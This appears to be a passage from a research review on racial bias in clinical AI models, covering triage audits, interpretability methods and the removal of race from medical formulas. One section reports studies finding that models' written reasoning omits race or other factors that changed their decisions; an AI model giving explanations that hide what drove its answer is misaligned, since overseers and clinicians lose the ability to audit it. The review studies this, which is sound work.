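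The scoring also counts more treatment as better, which is reasonable for a sickle cell crisis but not for every patient. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a study that avoids this problem by using real patients' outcomes. Philip Jarrett and colleagues, who published the study in *npj Digital Medicine*, used emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel Deaconess to pair patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open models which patient in each pair was more likely to deteriorate and should be seen first. Without any added details, the models performed well above chance.

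The researchers then added details to the summary of the patient who had deteriorated. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports 221,556 comparisons covering 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor made the model switch to the wrong patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and mentioning a psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5%. Stigmatizing wording raised the rate of these errors by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points compared with neutral wording. Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

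However, the added details had no real connection to the patient's outcome. If frequent visitors are less likely to deteriorate than other patients who seem equally ill, a model could be right to consider visit frequency and still fail the test. The two wordings compared again differed in substance as well as tone, since "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" and "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describe different medical situations. Still, heroin use that day is hardly a reason to make a patient wait longer.

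### When models triage the Black version as more urgent

In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) found that stated race had a consistent effect on models' urgency ratings. They changed only the race label in 120 real emergency cases from MIMIC-IV and had five models rate each version on the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent).

Changing "White" to "Black" altered the urgency rating in 6.2% to 10.6% of comparisons, depending on the model. Some of these changes were probably chance, because the models' outputs were randomly sampled, but chance can't easily explain their direction. Out of 1,440 comparisons, Llama rated the Black version of a patient as more urgent than the White version 99 times and as less urgent 11 times. This was a net shift toward greater urgency for the Black version in about 6% of comparisons.

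The researchers also built teams in which five copies of a model answered separately, discussed the case for two rounds and combined their answers. They tried four ways of organising the discussion with each of the five models. In all 20 combinations, the team rated the Black versions as more urgent on average, by up to 0.07 of a level. All 20 used the same cases, so they aren't independent evidence, and Wang and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences. But across 60 repeated runs, the teams rated the Black versions as more urgent on average in 57 and equally urgent in three.

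Removing all demographic words from the final step's input did not close the gap. By then, the triage levels and test orders from the five copies already differed between the Black and White versions. A model can therefore pass on a racial difference through ordinary clinical data, even if its input doesn't mention race.

Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, tested ten open models on notes about children. They added one phrase at a time about matters such as race, insurance, housing or how the child arrived, and told the models to ignore such information. Qwen2.5-7B still changed its triage level 16.0% of the time, compared with 5.3% for a version the researchers had trained further on triage cases. Larger models and medical models were not consistently more stable.

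These rates don't measure racial bias, because they combine all the phrases and compare each note containing one with a note that has no added phrase. A change after adding "White" counts as much as one after adding "Black". Some phrases could also matter medically, such as one about a limited ability to describe symptoms.

### Why do the results differ?

When race was stated, Wang and colleagues found small shifts towards more care for Black patients, as did Young and Matthews. In the Q-Pain cases, the average pain rating was higher for Black than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, though typically by only 0.03 points. The two studies reached different conclusions partly because Young and Matthews asked whether each difference could be due to chance, while Wang and colleagues asked whether the differences were in the same direction. Neither study found the human pattern of less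 care for Black patients.

Young and Matthews suggest that developers' training may have taught models to be careful when a text mentions race. They didn't test this, but it fits their finding that the shift was weaker with names. It would also explain why, in research they cite, the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 did recommend different treatment for different groups in Q-Pain.

Results also depend on the task. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) had ten models match words such as "compliant" and "non-compliant" with groups of patients. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no stereotype, the models averaged 0.61 for race. In a second task, the models invented a Black patient and a White patient and said which was more likely to be "adherent" and which "resistant".

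These tasks have no neutral answer and contain no medical facts, so the model has little to use except a stereotype. In a pain case, the model assesses one patient and can use the symptoms and vital signs. A model could do badly on the word task and still treat patients equally when it has a full description. But the stereotype might matter more when the medical facts are unclear or the model has to choose between two patients.

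The outcomes also mean different things. A higher pain rating, a more urgent triage level and a stronger drug all count as more care, but more care isn't always better. Among these studies, only Jarrett and colleagues' used patients' later deterioration to judge the effect of the edits.

Redacted notes are so revealing because they combine many weak cues, and none of the clinical audits tested such combinations. The closest comparison is the chat histories, which also contain many small hints and no racial label. The three models rarely identified a user as Black from these histories. The models might still detect the cues in a nursing note, and a model that a hospital has trained on its own past decisions may learn to use cues that a general model does not use. The three commercial models in the pain study were also small, cheap versions from 2025, so the results may not apply to the strongest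 models now available.

### When is a response to a word racial bias?

A cue can affect the priority of patients of every race in the same way and still widen the gap between them. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4o mini rated patients as more urgent if they had arrived by ambulance. In the hospital's records, White patients came by ambulance more often than Black patients with the same triage level, so a model that responds to ambulance arrival in the same way for everyone would tend to move White patients up the queue.

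In this example, the model may have responded to a delay instead of the ambulance. The ambulance sentence also mentioned delays in finding transport, while in the alternative the patient recognised the symptoms promptly and arrived by private car. Zhang also found that some descriptions moved the rating in the same direction whether they were positive or negative, so an audit needs neutral sentences for comparison.

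As in a linear model, the effect on the racial gap depends on how strongly the model responds to a word and how much more often the word appears for one group. Suppose that language doubting a patient's credibility causes a model to lower the priority of 10% of patients whose notes contain it, whatever their race. Beach and colleagues found such language in about 1.1% of notes on Black patients and 0.7% of notes on White patients. If the model makes one decision per note, the language will cause it to lower the priority in 110 of every 100,000 decisions about Black patients and 70 of every 100,000 about White patients.

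An auditor who swapped only the patient's stated race would find no bias, because the model treats both versions of each note identically. The absolute gap is small because the language is rare, but the model still lowers Black patients' priority 57% more often.

Whether this is racial bias depends on what the language records. If it reflects a real difference in risk, and staff apply it to everyone by the same standard, the model's response may be sound medical judgement. If staff use it more readily for Black patients, the model passes on their bias. If the language has no bearing on the decision, the response is a mistake for patients of every race but affects Black patients more often. For example, the treatment of a sickle cell crisis shouldn't change depending on whether staff write that a patient "has" severe pain or "insists" that the pain is severe.

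A model could also respond more strongly to the same words when the patient is Black. To test this, an auditor has to vary race and wording together and calculate:

(stigmatizing − neutral score for Black patients) − (stigmatizing − neutral score for White patients)

If a higher score means more treatment, a negative result means that the wording reduces treatment more for Black patients than for White patients. Suppose that stigmatizing language lowers the average treatment score from 80 to 60 for Black patients and from 80 to 70 for White patients. The result is −20 − (−10) = −10. A race swap in neutral notes would miss this difference, because both groups score 80 there. *Artificial Intolerance* combined all four of its racial groups with every version of the wording for obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, so its data could show whether the wording's effect differs by race for those conditions,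 but not for sickle cell disease, because all the patients in those cases were Black.

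## Can a model's internals or stated reasoning expose hidden use of race?

An auditor who uses counterfactual edits has to choose which cues to change, and cannot test every combination of weak cues in a nursing note. Researchers have therefore looked for information about race in the numbers models compute while processing a text, and checked whether race appears in the models' explanations of their answers.

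A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list at every layer. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers for each token. A concept such as race usually corresponds to a particular combination of many of these numbers, called a direction, rather than to a single number.

### Why a probe isn't enough

A probe is a classifier that predicts something from a model's activations. Probes have recovered race from chest X-ray models and from Llama as it summarized hospital stays.

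As the X-ray results showed, a model can contain information about race while hardly using it. Suppose a model represents each note with only two numbers, A and B. On average, A is 3 for Black patients and 1 for White patients, while B is 1 for both. A probe can predict race from A equally well whether the model bases its recommendations on A or on B alone.

A model can also fail to use information it should use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) cites a study of clinical triage in which hazards were detectable from a model's activations with an AUC of 0.98, yet four interventions failed to make the model act on those hazards.

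To test whether a model uses information, researchers change the activations and see what happens to the output. One method, steering, pushes the activations in a chosen direction. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) gets this direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of texts from those for another. For race, the formula would be:

new activations = old activations + α × (average for Black patients − average for White patients)

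Here α sets the strength. In the example the difference is (2, 0), so steering with α = 1 turns a typical White patient's (1, 1) into (3, 1).

Ablation removes the information instead, for example by setting A to 0 for everyone. This may disrupt the model, since a typical patient's A is 1 or 3. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that zeroing race and gender directions left some models unable to give a valid answer. They used affine editing, which sets the value to the midpoint between the groups, here 2.

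Steering shows that a direction can affect the output, though perhaps only at strengths that no real note would produce. Ablation is more useful to an auditor because it shows whether the model relied on the direction for a real note.

### A feature for "African American" and "cocaine"

A direction found by a probe doesn't come with an explanation of what else it represents. Sparse autoencoders try to provide one. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations, h, as a much longer list of numbers, z, from which it can approximately rebuild them:

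h ≈ Wz + b

For any token, nearly all the numbers in z are zero. Each position in z is a feature, and researchers hope that each feature responds to one concept. They name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

*Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) applied existing autoencoders with about 16,000 features to two of Google's open models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B. The published names of the features were often wrong for medical text. A feature named for vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements, and one named for highway development responded to blood vessels, apparently because of words such as "bypass". The researchers had another language model rename the features using hospital notes.

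They then recorded each feature's highest value in each discharge summary from Beth Israel Deaconess and trained a probe to predict whether the patient was Black or White. In both models, the most predictive feature was one for African American ethnicity. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger one, although only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

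These AUCs don't prove that the feature detects indirect cues. If 10% of the patients were Black, as in Adam and colleagues' data from the same hospital, and every mention of race concerned a Black patient, then 43% of Black patients' summaries would mention race. A feature that responded only to those mentions would have an AUC of 0.5 + 0.43/2 ≈ 0.72. This is an extreme case, since some of the mentions presumably concerned White patients. Still, a test on the 95.7% of summaries that don't mention race would be more convincing.

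The passages that activated the feature are better evidence. They included "African-American" and conditions more common among Black patients, such as gestational hypertension (high blood pressure in pregnancy). Others concerned cocaine use, incarceration, gunshot wounds and an altercation with the police. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar feature in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a larger model. In Gemma-2 9B, the five features most predictive of race also included one for family relationships, which fits the racial difference in how nurses mention relatives.

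To test whether the feature affected the model's judgements, the researchers steered with it on 500 summaries of hospital stays. They asked the models to state the patient's race, say whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent, and give reasons. Strengthening the feature increased the share of "yes" answers about belligerence by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed that share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

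The size of the increase is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers chose the steering strength partly by how many "yes" answers it produced. The comparison with White patients is also imperfect because the researchers had to use a feature from a later layer. The middle layers had none specific to White people, since the candidates there also responded to "white blood cell". And because the feature for Black patients also responds to violence and drugs, raising it may have conveyed more to the model than the patient's race. Still, the experiment shows that the model links these ideas closely enough for one feature to change its answer.

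### What changes when the feature is gone?

Ahsan and Wallace next asked the models to invent patients with certain conditions. Before any intervention, at least 85% of the invented patients were Black. Setting the feature to zero reduced that share considerably.

They also inserted "African-American" or "white" into real summaries and asked the models whether the patient was at risk of the condition. This time they removed every feature they could identify as racial or ethnic, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. The last column of the table shows how much this reduced the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no".

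| Condition | Invented patients who were Black | After removing the feature | Effect of removal on real summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 46% | 0.8% |
| Gestational hypertension | 85% | 52% | 1.1% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 73% | 2.9% |

The models did treat the two versions of the real summaries differently. For fibroids, the odds of "yes" were about 1.67 times as high for the Black version (a log-odds difference of 0.51). Removing the racial features lowered the ratio to about 1.58 (a difference of 0.46). On the Q-Pain cases, the smaller model favoured Black patients for pain relief and the larger one favoured White patients, and removing the features changed neither result. Removing them from five layers at once did no better.

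Removing the features that obviously represented race therefore left most of the difference from the inserted word. The information must have reached the output some other way, perhaps through features with medical names or parts of the activations that the autoencoder fails to capture. An auditor who saw little change after removing the "race features" could wrongly conclude that the model wasn't using race.

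### Where is race represented?

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, looked for where this information sits in another open model, OLMo-7B. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one text into the model's processing of another. When they copied the activations for "Male" into a single middle layer at twice their normal strength, every patient the model invented with multiple sclerosis was male. Information about race was more spread out across the layers. Patching either early or middle layers had some effect, and patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

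They also patched race into 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. The model classified the patient as at risk of depression about 8 percentage points more often with "Black" patched in than with "White". The gap varied a lot across four wordings of the question, with a reported spread of 5.8 points. Stating the patient's race in words instead, tested with one wording, gave a gap of 4.3 points. Patching therefore confirmed the direction of the effect, but a counterfactual edit would have found it too.

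Hu and colleagues compared direct mentions of race with indirect ones, such as a patient's language or country, in Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained separate probes on the two kinds of sentence and listed the vocabulary closest to each probe's direction. The lists for direct mentions included "Asian" and "African", while those for indirect mentions included "Moscow" for White patients and "Haiti" for Black patients. The researchers then searched the last four layers for individual neurons that pushed activations in these directions. They found many such neurons for race, and these differed between models. One neuron in Qwen was associated with "racism", "Harlem" and "segregation".

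The researchers next had the models guess patients' race from the indirect mentions. Llama classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian, an odd mistake because many of the White patients in these data spoke Russian. To test which neurons were responsible, the researchers reversed and amplified their activity on misclassified sentences. Changing the neurons for direct mentions eliminated each model's most common wrong answer, even though the sentences contained only indirect cues. At the mildest setting, Qwen answered correctly every time, Llama about 80% of the time and Mistral 75%. Changing the neurons for indirect mentions left many of the errors uncorrected.

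How active a neuron was proved a poor guide to its influence on the model's answer. Llama's neurons for indirect mentions of Asian patients were active throughout, but changing them had less effect than changing the less active neurons for direct mentions. An auditor who ranked neurons by activity would have started with the less influential ones. The model's task was to guess race, so the study doesn't show that the same neurons affect a diagnosis or treatment.

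All three studies used notes from Beth Israel Deaconess and, apart from the brief check of gpt-oss-20b, models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Larger models may represent race differently, and associations in the notes may differ at other hospitals.

### Larger models outside medicine

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied mortgage decisions by somewhat larger models, mainly Gemma-3 12B. They wrote 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or White name. The approval rates were almost identical, at 27.1% and 27.3%. But the average difference between the two groups' activations grew through the layers until just before the last one. Adding a large multiple of this difference to the middle layers turned nearly all of 32 approvals for applicants with White names into denials. Shifting the activations in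 the opposite direction for applicants with Black names had much less effect.

The researchers conclude that testing outputs alone is insufficient. However, the average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, and they multiplied it by as much as 40. No ordinary application would change the activations this much. As a control, they steered with differences between names of the same race, which changed far fewer decisions, but those differences were also smaller, so the steering was weaker. In Qwen2.5-14B, steering worked best on approvals for applicants with Black names, the opposite of Gemma. The results show that information about race could affect decisions under unusual conditions, but not that it affected the models' decisions without steering.

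A sparse autoencoder revealed no recognizable race feature in Gemma-3, although steering showed that the model encoded information about race. Failing to find a race feature is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent race.

Karvonen and Marks had more success at removing racial information in a hiring task. Adding realistic details about the employer caused models to favour Black applicants over White ones by up to 12 percentage points. For open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, affine editing at every layer reduced the gap to below 2.5 points. The editing also worked when the only cue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black or a mostly White university, although they had found the race direction using other texts.

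### Is an active feature clinical or racial?

Their success suggests that Ahsan and Wallace's method may have been part of the problem. Editing a direction at every layer can remove information that editing a few features in one layer would miss. But hiring is also an easier case, because an applicant's race has no bearing on the quality of a résumé and a model can ignore it without losing anything relevant. In a clinical note, information about race may be part of how the model represents an illness.

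Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues give an example with gender. They copied the model's activations for "prostate" from a prompt about prostate cancer into sentences about nurses, secretaries and other workers whom the model had described as women. The model switched to describing a man in 25 of 26 test sentences. Its representation of "prostate" therefore included information about gender, so removing everything that signals "male" could also damage what the model knows about prostate cancer.

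Liu measured this kind of damage in medical exam questions. A probe was somewhat better than chance at identifying errors on questions the model usually answered correctly. Steering in 29 set-ups didn't reduce the errors. Erasing the information the probe had used lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions had almost no effect. The error signal seems to have overlapped with information the model needed to answer correctly.

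Ahsan and Wallace suspect similar overlap between race and illness in realistic clinical tasks. If they are right, an auditor who finds an active feature must still decide whether it is "effectively race information in disguise". For example, a feature might be active for 60% of Black patients and 30% of White patients because it responds only to high blood pressure, which is present at those rates. Or 30% of each group might have high blood pressure, and the feature might also respond to other cues in the notes of another 30% of the Black patients. A probe predicting race from this feature would have an AUC of 0.65 in both cases.

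The auditor could use blood pressure readings to tell the two cases apart. Among Black patients with normal blood pressure, the feature would never be active in the first case but would be active for 30 of every 70 (43%) in the second. Even then, the auditor would have to check whether those cues carried other information about health. As with individual words, the auditor still needs an independent measure of illness.

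The closest 2026 test on real clinical text concerns gender. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama-3.1-8B about 16 diseases in discharge summaries. Changing one gender word in the prompt altered 9.7% to 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease. The summaries stayed the same, so the stated gender presumably sometimes contradicted their pronouns, which may have confused the model. Two standard steering methods corrected only 3 and 19 more answers than they spoiled. The researchers' own method, which changes only selected answers, did better, but changing the gender word still altered 38% of the answers about high blood pressure.

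### Does the written reasoning mention race?

Many models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before or alongside an answer. The reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In Ahsan and Wallace's steering experiment, the prompt made the models state the patient's race first, but none of their explanations mentioned race. One steered answer instead cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication.

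Karvonen and Marks found the same thing without changing any activations. They examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never acknowledged either.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned this into a general test. They make two versions of each case and count the pairs in which the decision differs. A factor counts as an "unverbalized bias" if the changes go significantly more often in one direction and the reasoning cites the factor in no more than 30% of the changed pairs. Suppose that a model offers pain relief only to the White version of a patient in 60 pairs and only to the Black version in 30. The test statistic is:

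(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10

Chance alone would produce a value this high about once in 600 tests. If the reasoning cited race in 9 of the 90 changed pairs, or 10%, the bias would count as unverbalized.

The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on hiring, loans and university admissions. In one hiring test, where names suggested applicants' race, four models favoured Black applicants by 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points, usually without citing race. In another, labelled "race", six of the seven models cited race too often for a bias to count as unverbalized. Models may therefore discuss race more readily when a text states it than when a name suggests it. If so, their stated reasoning would be less useful for auditing redacted notes, where only indirect cues remain.

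A model's written reasoning can be a poor guide to how it reached its answer, even when the edited detail is clinical. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited exam questions, for example by replacing "acute" mountain sickness with "chronic". One model still reasoned about the acute form. Across 11 open models, the reasoning didn't mention the new detail and the answer stayed the same in 72.9% of such edits. An unchanged answer was often acceptable, since doctors found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of the edited questions they reviewed. But corrupting the written reasoning also left accuracy about the same, which suggests that the models didn't depend on it much. The demographic edits covered age and sex, not race.

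Even faithful reasoning might never mention race. A model could explain that it expects a patient to become belligerent because the notes mention jail and call the patient "difficult". An auditor who searched this explanation for racial terms would find none, although both details may partly reflect how police and hospital staff treated the patient.

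## What should be done with a proxy once it is found?

If a hospital finds that a word in its notes acts as a proxy for race in a clinical model, it can delete the word, rewrite the notes, train the model to hide race, or instruct it to ignore race. It can also change what the model predicts, include race openly as an input, or leave the word in place and monitor what happens to patients. The choice should depend mainly on whether the word helps predict patients' true need, and whether it does so equally well in each racial group.

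An auditor can test this with a regression that predicts need, using a measure that depends as little as possible on past decisions about care:

log-odds of need = b + w × word + r × Black + d × (word × Black) + other inputs

"Word" is 1 if the notes contain the word and 0 if they don't. "Black" is 1 for Black patients and 0 for White patients. The word raises the log-odds of need by w for a White patient and by w + d for a Black patient, so it is equally informative for both if d is zero. If r isn't zero, Black and White patients differ in need even when their records look the same and lack the word, so the model is probably missing some relevant information.

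This leads to a simple rule:

1. If the model's target records spending or past decisions instead of need, change the target before judging any word.
2. If the word doesn't help predict need in either group, delete it, along with any words that could replace it.
3. If the word helps equally in both groups, keep it and monitor the results.
4. If the word helps more in one group, improve the record, or include race so that the model can give the word a different weight in each group.

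Estimating d takes a lot of data. An estimate near zero may only mean that the sample had too few patients to detect a difference.

| Option | Most useful when | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change the target | The target records unequal care | The new target may also be biased |
| Include race | An input is less reliable for one group | The model copies inequality if the target is biased |
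| Delete the word | It has no clinical signal for the decision | Other words replace it |
| Rewrite the note | The fact matters but the tone doesn't | Rewriting can change the facts |
| Train the model to hide race | Nothing linked to race bears on the decision | The model loses clinical information |
| Tell the model to ignore race | Other safeguards are in place | It often has little effect |
| Keep the word and monitor | It predicts need equally well for everyone | Harm can take years to detect |

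### Changing the target

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for changing the target. It examines a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million Americans a year. The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that the most expensive patients needed the most help.

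The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same scores. These differences appeared in laboratory tests and blood pressure readings, so the finding doesn't rest only on doctors' diagnoses.

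The algorithm predicted costs well for both groups. At the median score, care cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. An audit that only compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers such as transport and work commitments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' own bias could reduce spending on Black patients.

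They then trained three new models on the same inputs, again without race, and changed only the target. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Black share of the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
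| Avoidable costs | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the group. But the model also found fewer of the most expensive patients, which matters because the programme is partly meant to save money.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that, at the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The paper's better-known figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than from training a model on a different target. The simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until patients at the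 margin were equally ill.

Chronic conditions are a better target than costs, but they are still recorded only if they are diagnosed. This matters less for high blood pressure, which doctors don't seem to miss more often in Black patients, than for anxiety and depression. A mental health programme would need something like a symptom survey.

Checking a target can take relatively little data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a method called AEquity on the same problem and reports that 1,024 patients, or 3% of the available data, were enough to identify the target with the least bias.

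Sometimes a hospital can't change the target, perhaps because it buys the model from a vendor. The choice of inputs then matters more. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* examines this choice using the same case. Suppose two patients have identical illnesses, but the Black patient's care cost $2,000 less last year because of poor access to doctors. Last year's cost predicts next year's cost very well, so including it improves the model by the usual measures. But it also lowers the Black patient's score for a reason unrelated to need. Removing it would make the model worse at predicting costs but might make it better at finding sick patients.

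### Including race when the record is less reliable for one group

In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue for including race openly. They predicted which of 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black, would develop colorectal cancer within ten years.

A family history of this cancer raises a person's risk, but only people who know their relatives' medical history can report it. Among Black participants, 5.9% reported a family history and 7.2% said they didn't know, compared with 8.4% and 4.4% of White participants. Yet Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5% compared with 1.3%), so their lower rate of reported family history probably reflects missing information.

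A model without race multiplied the odds of cancer by 1.26 for anyone who reported a family history. When the researchers added race and let the weight of family history vary with it, the multiplier was 1.80 for White participants and 1.02 for Black participants. In the regression above, family history takes the place of the word. Its effect for White participants is e^w = 1.80, and e^d = 0.564 is the adjustment for Black participants:

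1.80 × 0.564 ≈ 1.02

A reported family history therefore gave almost no information about a Black participant's risk. Having none on record was also less reassuring for Black participants, who had 1.38 times the odds of White participants among people who reported none. The model without race underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated White participants' risk.

Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half of participants from 66.1% to 74.4%, so more Black people would be prioritized for screening. The AUC among Black participants rose only from 0.608 to 0.611, as expected, because raising every Black participant's score by the same factor doesn't change how they rank against each other. An auditor who looked only at the AUC within each group would miss most of the effect.

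Poor family records probably explain only a small part of the change in who counts as high-risk. Suppose 10% of people truly have a family history and it raises their risk by 80%. Even if no Black participant knew about theirs, the average risk among Black participants with none on record would be only 8% higher than that of people who truly have none. The observed difference was 38%. Zink and colleagues say that unequal screening, access to care and environmental factors probably also contribute. Including race corrects the estimate but doesn't show which of these is responsible.

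The same reasoning applies to words in notes. For example, the absence of "reddened" is less reassuring in a patient with dark skin. Skin tone would be a better input than race here, because it directly causes the problem. It is better still to improve the record itself where hospitals can, for example by asking every patient about family history in the same way.

### When including race copies past decisions

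In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026) found that including race had the opposite effect. They used data from 376,211 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient. The inputs included age, vital signs, triage level and the text of the patient's main complaint. They trained one model with race and one without, and repeated the training 50 times to average out chance differences.

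Adding race raised the average predicted chance of admission by 1.9 percentage points for White patients and lowered it by 3.1 points for Black patients and 5.0 points for Hispanic patients. When the researchers balanced the group sizes and then shuffled the race labels, the shifts nearly disappeared, so they depended on race itself. The overall AUC was 0.838 without race and 0.839 with it.

The model with race identified 43.2% of the Black patients whom the hospital admitted, compared with 53.5% for the model without race, or about 735 fewer of the 7,113 admitted Black patients in the test data. The model with race also wrongly flagged about 770 fewer Black patients whom the hospital sent home, so its overall accuracy for Black patients was about the same.

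The study can't show which model is better for patients, because its target is what the hospital decided, not what patients needed. The hospital admitted 43% of White patients and 29% of Black patients. If Black patients were less ill than White patients with the same recorded details, adding race made the predictions more accurate. If doctors needed stronger grounds to admit a Black patient than a White one, adding race led the model to reproduce that difference. In that case, some of the 770 patients the model no longer flagged may have needed admission.

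Licoppe and colleagues recommend against including race in this kind of model without first testing its effects, and suggest that race may be more useful for auditing. Their advice is reasonable for a model of past admissions, and it is compatible with the cancer study, whose model predicted whether people developed cancer. A cancer diagnosis can still depend on screening, but much less than an admission depends on the doctor's judgement.

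### What happened when medicine removed race from its formulas?

Many standard medical formulas included race long before machine learning. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) counts at least 42 that include race. Critics began campaigning against these formulas around 2019. By May 2026, medical societies had removed race from formulas for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and the chance of a successful vaginal birth after a caesarean. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools*, a November 2026 review by the health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools.

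Removing race from the kidney formula is the clearest success. The formula estimated kidney function from a waste product in the blood, then raised the result by about 16% for Black patients, on the theory that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* explains that this made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and eligibility for transplants. Twelve health systems around Philadelphia dropped race from this and three other formulas. According to AONL's *Health systems remove race from clinical algorithms*, 721 patients then joined the kidney transplant list or moved up it. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney in 2023.

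Progress has been uneven. *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that health systems still differ in how far they have adopted the kidney formula published in 2021. Seven health systems in a New York City programme removed race from one of three priority formulas in the programme's first two years, according to the city's *CERCA Program Evaluation 2021 2023*. Two medical societies refused to remove race from formulas for chest surgery and fractures caused by osteoporosis, arguing that the loss of accuracy would be unfair to underserved patients.

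Removing race doesn't make a formula free of assumptions about it. Lung tests compare how much air a patient can blow out in one second with a healthy person's expected result. The older equations set a lower expected result for Black patients, while the newer one uses a single average for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi worked out what the new equation implies about the cause of the gap:

implied share of the gap due to harmful exposures = (new expected value − old Black value) / (old White value − old Black value)

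If the old values were 3.5 litres for a White patient and 3.0 for a Black patient of the same age, sex and height, and the new value is 3.31 litres for both, the new value closes 0.31/0.5 = 62% of the gap from the Black patient's old value. They found the same share in national survey data. Using the new equation therefore amounts to assuming that pollution, hazardous work and other harmful conditions cause 62% of the gap. An earlier estimate, from a team that included both of them, was 26%. Neither number establishes how much of the gap harmful conditions cause, but a formula has to treat some part of it as normal.

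The right choice also depends on what the test result is used for. A lower expected value for lung function can hide lung disease in a Black patient who needs treatment. But some jobs, such as firefighting, require a minimum result, and a higher expected value can disqualify a healthy Black applicant.

Accuracy alone isn't enough to choose between the equations. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested an obviously flawed equation that set the same expected result for every adult. It predicted death within ten years with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for the new equation and 0.604 for the old one. The flawed equation probably did better because lung capacity falls with age, so a low score was partly a sign of being older.

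These formulas have only a few inputs, so removing race removes most of the information about it. But a model that uses clinical notes can infer race from the thousands of words in them, so leaving out the race field mainly makes the model's use of race harder to see.

Patients may prefer that a model use race openly rather than through a proxy. Adibi and Sadatsafavi describe a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries in which 75% were comfortable with race as an input to medical formulas, but only 47% with postcode. If a doctor explained why race was included, 88% were comfortable with it. The sample wasn't representative of any country, but the result is a reason not to assume that people will find a proxy more acceptable than race itself.

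### Deleting words, rewriting notes and hiding race

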